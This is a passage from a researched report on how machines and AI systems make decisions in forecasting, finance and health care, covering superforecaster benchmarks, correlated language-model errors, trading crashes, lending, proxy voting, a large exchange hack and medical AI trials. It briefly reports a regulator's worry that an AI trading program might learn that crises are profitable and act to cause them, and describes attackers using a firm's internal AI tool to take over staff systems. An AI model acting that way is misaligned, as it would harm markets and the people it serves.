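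The best-known long record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988. Joyce Berg and colleagues compared its prices with 964 polls over five American presidential elections and found the market closer to the final result 74% of the time. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that polls measure opinion on the day rather than forecast the result. When they adjusted the polls because early leads usually shrink, the polls did better than the market.

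The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested teams more directly in the Good Judgment Project. They entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament on world events, which a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Forecasters working in online teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, but teams of "superforecasters", the top 2% of the volunteers, beat the markets by 15% to 30%.

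The way the project combined forecasts also improved its results. If five people with different evidence each put an event at 70%, the best combined estimate is higher than 70%, because each lacks the evidence that persuaded the others. If they all read the same article, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. The project therefore pushed its averages towards 0% or 100%, but less for teams whose members had already shared what they knew.

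These results support the forgotten half of the forecast, within limits. The questions had clear answers that were known within months, and the forecasters predicted events but did not have to choose policies. A team that estimates the chance of a recession well may still disagree about how much unemployment to accept in order to reduce inflation.

### Bots against professionals

AI systems now compete with these teams. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated test of 1,000 questions about future events, expert forecasters clearly beat the best AI model on a sample of 200. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* included a model tested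 in October 2025 and found that superforecasters still led by 0.017 points, about a year's progress for the models.

By July 2026 the superforecasters' lead over AI had nearly gone. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Both sides are teams of a sort, since the human figure is the median of many forecasts and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models.

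Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared new machines with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had acknowledged this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) pointed out another problem in *The Copier Line*, which is that the test gives forecasters the current price on questions taken from prediction markets. By August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it. A program could therefore come close to the top by copying a price that a network of people had already worked out.

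A contest on the forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by using current ones, which it hides from the bots. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two scores are too close to zero to show which team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

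Adding members helped teams of bots only up to a point. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### The fund without managers

In April 2016 a group of programmers launched The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund with members but no managers. It was a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared record of payments in a currency called ether. Within a month, thousands of people had paid in about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million.

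In return they received tokens, each worth one vote. Anyone could propose a project, and volunteer "curators" checked the identity of each recipient. If enough token holders voted and a majority approved, the program would release the money without a manager's signature.

The voting rules discouraged opposition. A member who voted could not sell or withdraw until the vote closed, so someone who expected a bad project to pass had a reason to leave instead of voting against it. Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer pointed this out in May and called for a moratorium. Condorcet's theorem gives little reason to trust a vote when its rules discourage doubters from taking part.

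The DAO never financed a project. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the procedure for leaving. The program moved a departing member's share into a new fund, then ran code supplied by that member, and only then set the member's balance to zero. The attacker's code restarted the procedure before the balance changed, so the program moved the same share again, and then many more times.

The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. Members could watch but had no quick way to stop the program. Volunteers eventually used the same flaw to move the remaining money to safety.

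The rules kept the stolen ether in the new fund for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write a new version of the network's software. It moved the money into an account from which investors could claim refunds. On 20 July most of the people running the network's computers adopted it. A minority refused, arguing that nobody should rewrite the record to undo a result the code had allowed. They kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

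The DAO's designers had left out human managers, but the fund still depended on people who could change the underlying system. Those people were not the fund's voters, and investors had no formal right to their help. A single programming error also exposed all the members' money at once, although having thousands of them judge projects had seemed to spread the risk.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

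Adding another AI agent to a vote takes only some computing time, but Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters judge independently. Copies of a model have the same training, so a misconception in one is usually present in all of them. Their answers can still differ, because a model's output is partly random. Voting can cancel errors caused by this randomness, but not a mistake that most of the copies make.

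Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Much of their training text probably overlaps, and the questions they still get wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong answer.

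In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had been equally accurate but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. By Kish's formula, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent voters, while panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

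Forecasting shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, compared with 2.1 if the correlation is 0.2.

Correlated errors also matter when decision-makers act separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low has much less chance of being judged fairly by other firms.

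### When several agents beat one

A team does better if something can check its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. A reliable checker could pick out that answer even when most of the models were wrong and the vote failed.

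Even a perfect checker cannot choose a correct answer that no model gave, which limits how well a team can do. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). Combining different models can raise this limit. On nine optimisation tasks in *The Interaction Tax* (2026), each team of three copies of the same model scored zero on at least one task, but a team of three different models never did.

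Discussion can waste that variety. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three small models with a simple vote over nine separate answers from the same models. The vote was more accurate on three of the four tests and cost less. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member could alone, even when the agents were told who the expert was. The agents compromised instead of deferring to the expert, but compromising also limited the damage a hostile member could do.

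Whether a team does better than an individual also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget, in 260 set-ups. On financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

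In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that splitting agents into separate teams can combine the benefits of sharing and independence. They gave 100 agents, all running the same model, tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code or writing formal proofs. When the agents worked in ten separate teams of ten, the best team's result beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. It also beat the result of a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that large, though they did so only a few times.

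The agents in a team posted their discoveries on a shared forum and built on one another's work. On one task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten lone agents 69.1, and a team of ten 79.0. In a team of 100, building on one another's work drew all the agents towards one solution. Keeping teams separate let some of them find a better solution.

Wang and colleagues point out that without an automatic scorer, choosing the best team would be a separate problem. A bank faces that problem with every loan, because it may not learn for years whether the borrower will repay.

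## Which financial decisions do machines make, and with what results?

The gains and losses from machine decisions are easier to count in finance than in most fields, because most results there are in money, but the decisions themselves are harder to count. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms and markets. The survey found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these ran largely on their own but left critical or ambiguous cases to people. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous, and most of the models did jobs with little impact on the business or its customers.

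The 2% figure makes machine decisions look rarer than they are, because the survey counted uses rather than decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 uses for AI. One is a fully autonomous filter that screens a million card payments a day, and the other 49 help staff write reports. Only 2% of the bank's uses are autonomous, but the filter makes nearly all the decisions. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2024) notes that the survey had 118 respondents and defined AI as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines". Under that definition, a bank could reasonably leave out an ordinary credit-scoring formula, even though it may refuse thousands of loans.

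The result also depends on which firms take part. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a different survey from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Across the economy, large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. The Bank and the FCA scheduled their next survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving towards "increasingly autonomous" AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without approval for each step.

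### What faster trading is worth

A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares usually gives the order to a program that sells a few hundred at a time, because selling them all at once would push the price down. A person sets the amount and the deadline, and the program chooses the moment, price and exchange for each sale. The buyer is often another program, run by a high-frequency trading firm that may hold the shares for less than a second. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted that, by most estimates, such firms accounted for at least half of American stock trading.

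Investors benefit from automated trading mainly through a narrower spread, the difference between the price at which they can buy a share and the price at which they can sell it. If a share costs $20.02 to buy and sells for $20.00, someone who buys a thousand shares and immediately sells them loses $20. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes for a few stocks at a time, so Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld could compare stocks before and after the change. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), they found that the change increased automated trading and narrowed spreads, especially for large companies.

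In April 2012, by contrast, Canada's regulator made high-frequency trading more expensive by charging firms for the number of messages they sent to exchanges. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by 30% and spreads rose by 9%. A 9% rise in the two-cent spread above would cost the investor another $1.80.

Some of this speed helps only the fastest firm. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied races on the London Stock Exchange, in which several firms try to be the first to trade on the same price change. For each of the largest companies' shares, a race took place about once a minute and typically lasted five to ten millionths of a second, too short for a person to compete however easy the decision. They estimated that ending these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

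### Nine per cent of the volume

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed this "flash crash" in a joint report that September.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. an American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The manager set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

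Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency firms buy them but do not want to keep them, so they trade them back and forth. Volume doubles to 20,000 even though no one has bought the contracts to hold, and the program now sells 1,800.

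In 14 seconds just after 2:45 that afternoon, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose.

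The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved abnormally. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, hardly any buyers remained. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them.

The selling program was probably one cause among several. The exchange's owner, CME Group, pointed out that the program accounted for less than 9% of the volume while it ran. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. But the fund manager's choice of program mattered. Within the previous year, the manager had made a sale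 of similar size using manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, suffered a different kind of failure on 1 August 2012. The SEC explained how it happened in a 2013 order.

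Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme aimed at small investors. The code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and no colleague checked the work.

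When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. A customer's order for a thousand shares could trigger purchases of many times that number.

Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused the flag to switch on Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million and merged with a rival the following year.

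Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm also had no control to stop orders automatically when its total position became too large.

Both failures involved decisions simple enough for a person to make. A clerk can understand that selling should slow down when buyers disappear, or that buying should stop when an order is complete. A clerk who forgot the second rule might place a few unwanted orders before a colleague noticed. Automation makes this mistake less likely on any one order, but it can repeat a mistake millions of times before anyone finds the cause.

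### Would AI traders follow the herd?

Regulators now worry that more capable programs could react alike on a larger scale. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms using similar models and data might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said a trading program might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In December, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that AI agents brought new risks mainly because they could do things "at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Crowdfund Insider reports that a group set up by the Bank and the FCA planned to examine market contagion and dependence on a few model suppliers in 2026.

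These warnings are predictions, and the experimental evidence for them is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a trading game that people had played in an earlier experiment. They report that the models relied more on their own information than people did and were less likely to follow the crowd. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, however, the models could be led to follow the crowd where doing so was profitable.

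That experiment tests whether a trader copies other traders. The Financial Policy Committee was also concerned that models with similar training could reach the same conclusion independently. When they get a question wrong, language models often give the same wrong answer. Similar trading models could therefore sell at the same time even if none of them copied the others.

### Who gets a loan?

There is better evidence from lending that machines can reduce errors. In a randomised experiment at an American car-finance company, 140,000 loan applications went to either a program or employees. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams report in *Rise of the Machines* that the program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. For example, if 100 in every 1,000 of the employees' loans had defaulted, about 93 in every 1,000 of the program's would have.

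The program's advantage was greater on more complex loans, which supports the reason given in the 2007 forecast. It was also greater where employees' incentives conflicted with the lender's interests. Part of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding this conflict rather than from handling complexity, and a lender could also reduce the conflict by changing how it pays its staff.

Automation can also widen access to credit. Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn (2002) examined mortgages that Freddie Mac, a government-backed American company, had bought through programmes for people who had trouble getting loans. Human reviewers rated about 52% of the mortgages acceptable, while Freddie Mac's program accepted 87% and predicted defaults more accurately. Freddie Mac sold access to the program, so it had an interest in a good result. But all the borrowers had already received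 their loans, so the comparison has no missing outcomes like those of New York's jailed defendants.

The gains do not reach everyone equally. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid more for mortgages than other borrowers with equivalent risk. Lenders with fully online applications charged them a similar extra amount on one major type of mortgage and a smaller extra amount on another, so removing the loan officer did not reliably remove the difference. A pricing formula can preserve it if, for example, it charges more to people who are less likely to shop around.

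When a customer pays by card, a program estimates the risk of fraud and approves or declines the payment while the customer waits. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, reported using more than 100 AI models to block $10.53 billion in risky funds between early 2025 and early 2026, according to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026). The amount saved may be lower, because some of the blocked transfers may have been legitimate and some customers might have spotted the scam themselves.

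### Choosing investments

An index fund chooses investments by a rule that requires hardly any intelligence. The fund buys the shares in a published index, usually in proportion to each company's value, and adjusts its holdings when the index changes. By the end of 2023, American index funds held more money than American funds whose managers pick investments. Investors choose index funds mainly for their low fees. Following the rule requires no analysis of the companies, because it relies on the prices that other investors have set.

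Programs that advise individuals, known as robo-advisers, have more varied results. Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi (2019) studied one at an Indian brokerage in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*. Customers who had owned fewer than five stocks spread their money more widely and earned better returns after adopting it. Customers who had owned more than ten stocks traded more, but their performance did not improve on average. The program also reduced some common mistakes, such as selling winning shares too early and holding on to losing ones. Customers still had to approve its trades, so the program only supported their decisions.

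### Who casts a fund's votes?

Investment funds also vote at companies' annual meetings, on matters such as executives' pay and who sits on the board. Many rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset-management arm announced that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies and use its own AI tool, Proxy IQ, instead. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, said the bank would "rely solely" on this tool and warned that it could become a new gatekeeper.

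Other accounts describe the tool as an aid to human decisions. Banking Dive reports that it analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and helps to make voting decisions. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026) says that the bank's own specialists decide with the tool's help. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Stewardship Conflicts of Interest Policy*, an appointed staff member is responsible for the votes and works with those specialists and the portfolio managers. If each meeting had ten items, these people would have more than 30,000 votes to consider and little time to question the tool's analysis.

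The evidence that AI decides votes is even weaker for the bank Wells Fargo. *Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) also describes the bank's new voting platform as AI-driven, but Wells Fargo (2026) announced a system that follows the bank's own policy, with administrative support from the technology company Broadridge. Such a system could apply a fixed rule, such as opposing directors who miss too many meetings, without any AI. Reports that large asset managers let AI decide their votes therefore go further than the banks' own descriptions.

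The reasons for the change are unusually close to the 2007 argument. In a speech reported by ESG Dive, SEC director Brian Daly recommended AI to managers who struggle with the "scale and complexity" of voting, and said it could produce recommendations "pretty much, for free". Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) adds that he did not want AI capable of casting votes to replace human judgement.

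But much of the workload came from regulation rather than technology. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traced it to a 1988 government letter and a 2003 SEC rule, after which managers believed they should vote on everything. Hiring a proxy adviser was the cheapest way to do so. Regulators could therefore reduce the workload by letting managers skip unimportant votes. Politics also contributed to the change. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had called the advisers "incompetent", and in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their role.

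The first results do not show whether AI has changed the outcome of votes. Carter, Carlock and colleagues, in *Staying Alive*, found that executive pay plans opposed by ISS, the largest proxy adviser, received 28 percentage points less support in 2026 than those it backed, up from 26 points in 2025. They concluded that ISS's influence had not faded. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, thought advisers' recommendations had become less decisive as investors did more of their own analysis. The wider gap does not settle the question, because ISS opposed fewer pay plans in 2026 than in 2025, and those it still opposed may have been the ones investors disliked most anyway.

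*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes a more thorough form of delegation, in which language models represent a fund's investors. Each investor usually owns too little of any company to make reading its documents worthwhile. A model could read the documents for every investor, but it would first have to learn what each one wanted.

### How much did AI matter in the Binance theft?

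AI agents can now spend money as well as recommend how to spend it. In August 2026 Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from customers' accounts. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) notes that Agent OS has no built-in limit on losses. Customers have to set their own limits, which they can do on separate subaccounts.

Two months later, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance itself. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, though North Korea denied involvement. Constantin (2026) reports the exchange's account of the attack in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

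In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a programming tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance discovered the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September one of them, posing as a project director, approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

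On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. Binance promised to cover customers' losses.

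*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blamed employees' "vibe coding" in its headline, meaning letting AI write software from instructions in ordinary language. Ori Segal, who runs a cybersecurity company, gave AI a smaller role. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argued that only the use of the victim's own AI was new. He said the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reuse of credentials were familiar methods, and "none of it required a model".

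Binance's account fits Segal's view better. The attack began with a poisoned download and a fake employer, and the attackers used AI at one step, when they moved from one employee's computer to others. That step may still have mattered, because an internal tool can have access that an outsider lacks. Nothing in the account suggests that the AI tool decided to move the money. The speed of the transfers suggests that ordinary software approved them without waiting for a person. A delay on unusually large withdrawals might have limited the loss whether or not the attackers had used AI.

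### Why firms delegated

Speed explains most automated trading, and the number of payments explains automated fraud checks. Index funds grew because they were cheap. In lending, programs are cheaper than staff and, in at least some markets, also make fewer mistakes. The car-loan experiment and shareholder voting best support the argument from complexity, but lenders would have had a reason to automate simple loans too, and JPMorgan's staff remain responsible for its votes.

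After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and later stopped trades outside a band around the recent price. Firms kept trading by machine, even after Knight's collapse, because human traders would have been too slow to compete. If they had automated mainly to avoid disasters, these failures should have led some of them to reconsider.

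## Which health decisions do machines make, and with what results?

Medical mistakes can be harder to discover than bad loans, which a bank finds out about within a few years. A patient may never learn that a doctor missed something. Health care also involves separate decisions about what is wrong with a patient, which treatment to use and, often, whether an insurer or a public programme will pay. The best evidence for machines comes from screening, where programs help doctors find disease. Machines have only recently begun to prescribe drugs, and their part in decisions about payment has led to lawsuits.

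### One reader or two?

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each woman's images separately because one alone misses too many cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes understaffed programmes in which radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. The workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. The shortage of staff is the main reason given for using AI in screening.

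The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a program could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. After a few exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the other had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

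A radiologist therefore looked at every woman's images, and people decided whom to call back for tests. The program only gave advice about whether the images showed cancer, but it decided by itself whether a second person would look at them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives results for the first 80,033 women in the trial. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. In the whole trial, they found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI (338 cancers) and 5.0 without it (262). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, adds that AI cut the reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false alarms.

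Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Either the readers missed these cancers or the cancers grew quickly after the scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000).

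The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than the usual rate. Their best estimate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result met their criterion. ecancer carried a press release with the claim that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. This claim is too strong because the confidence interval includes a possible increase.

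Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening catches. With AI it was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, compared with 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. But finding harmless tumours also raises sensitivity. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. The expert panel was optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

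How useful this result is depends on why a programme uses AI. If it cannot hire enough radiologists, it needs to know only that AI does no harm while saving nearly half the reading, and MASAI provides good evidence of that. A programme with plenty of radiologists would want proof that AI prevents serious illness, which is not yet available.

The German study covered 463,094 women in ordinary screening. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. They chose when to use it, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the result is in the same direction.

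### The alarm that came too late

Hundreds of hospitals adopted an American program for detecting sepsis before outsiders had published a thorough test of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with their medical records software, offered a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk. Hospitals used it because busy staff can overlook the first signs.

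Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them. It therefore missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false.

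A common measure of such models is the chance that they rank a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model to their own patients before using it.

The model's inputs included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the doctor may learn nothing new from the alert. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. Two years later, another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, tested the original model on about 77,000 hospital stays. When the team counted only the scores from before doctors had begun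 to respond, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance.

Other sepsis programs have done better. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied one developed at Johns Hopkins University and used in five hospitals. Patients with sepsis whom the program flagged were less likely to die if a doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

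### A second opinion in Nairobi

Unlike screening programs, which look for one disease in one kind of record, language models can comment on almost any complaint, which makes them attractive where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of academic training handle much of primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to catch clinical officers' mistakes, partly because of the shortage of staff.

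The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a clinical officer finishes typing part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the model checks it in the background. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may ignore. The officer must read a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. Officers also seemed to learn from it, since the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Slightly fewer patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better (3.8%, against 4.3% of the others), but that difference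 could easily be chance. Several members of the research team worked for Penda or OpenAI.

A later randomised trial used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

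Experts reading the officers' notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make the same care look better. Most patients in primary care recover regardless of what the officer writes, so the researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

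Officers often failed to use good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was justified only 28% of the time. The officers mostly erred by following the machine too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

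A single case can matter a great deal to the patient yet hardly change a trial's average result. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that after a prompt from AI Consult she listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home", she said. The tool cost about four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues warned that long reliance on such tools could weaken officers' own skills.

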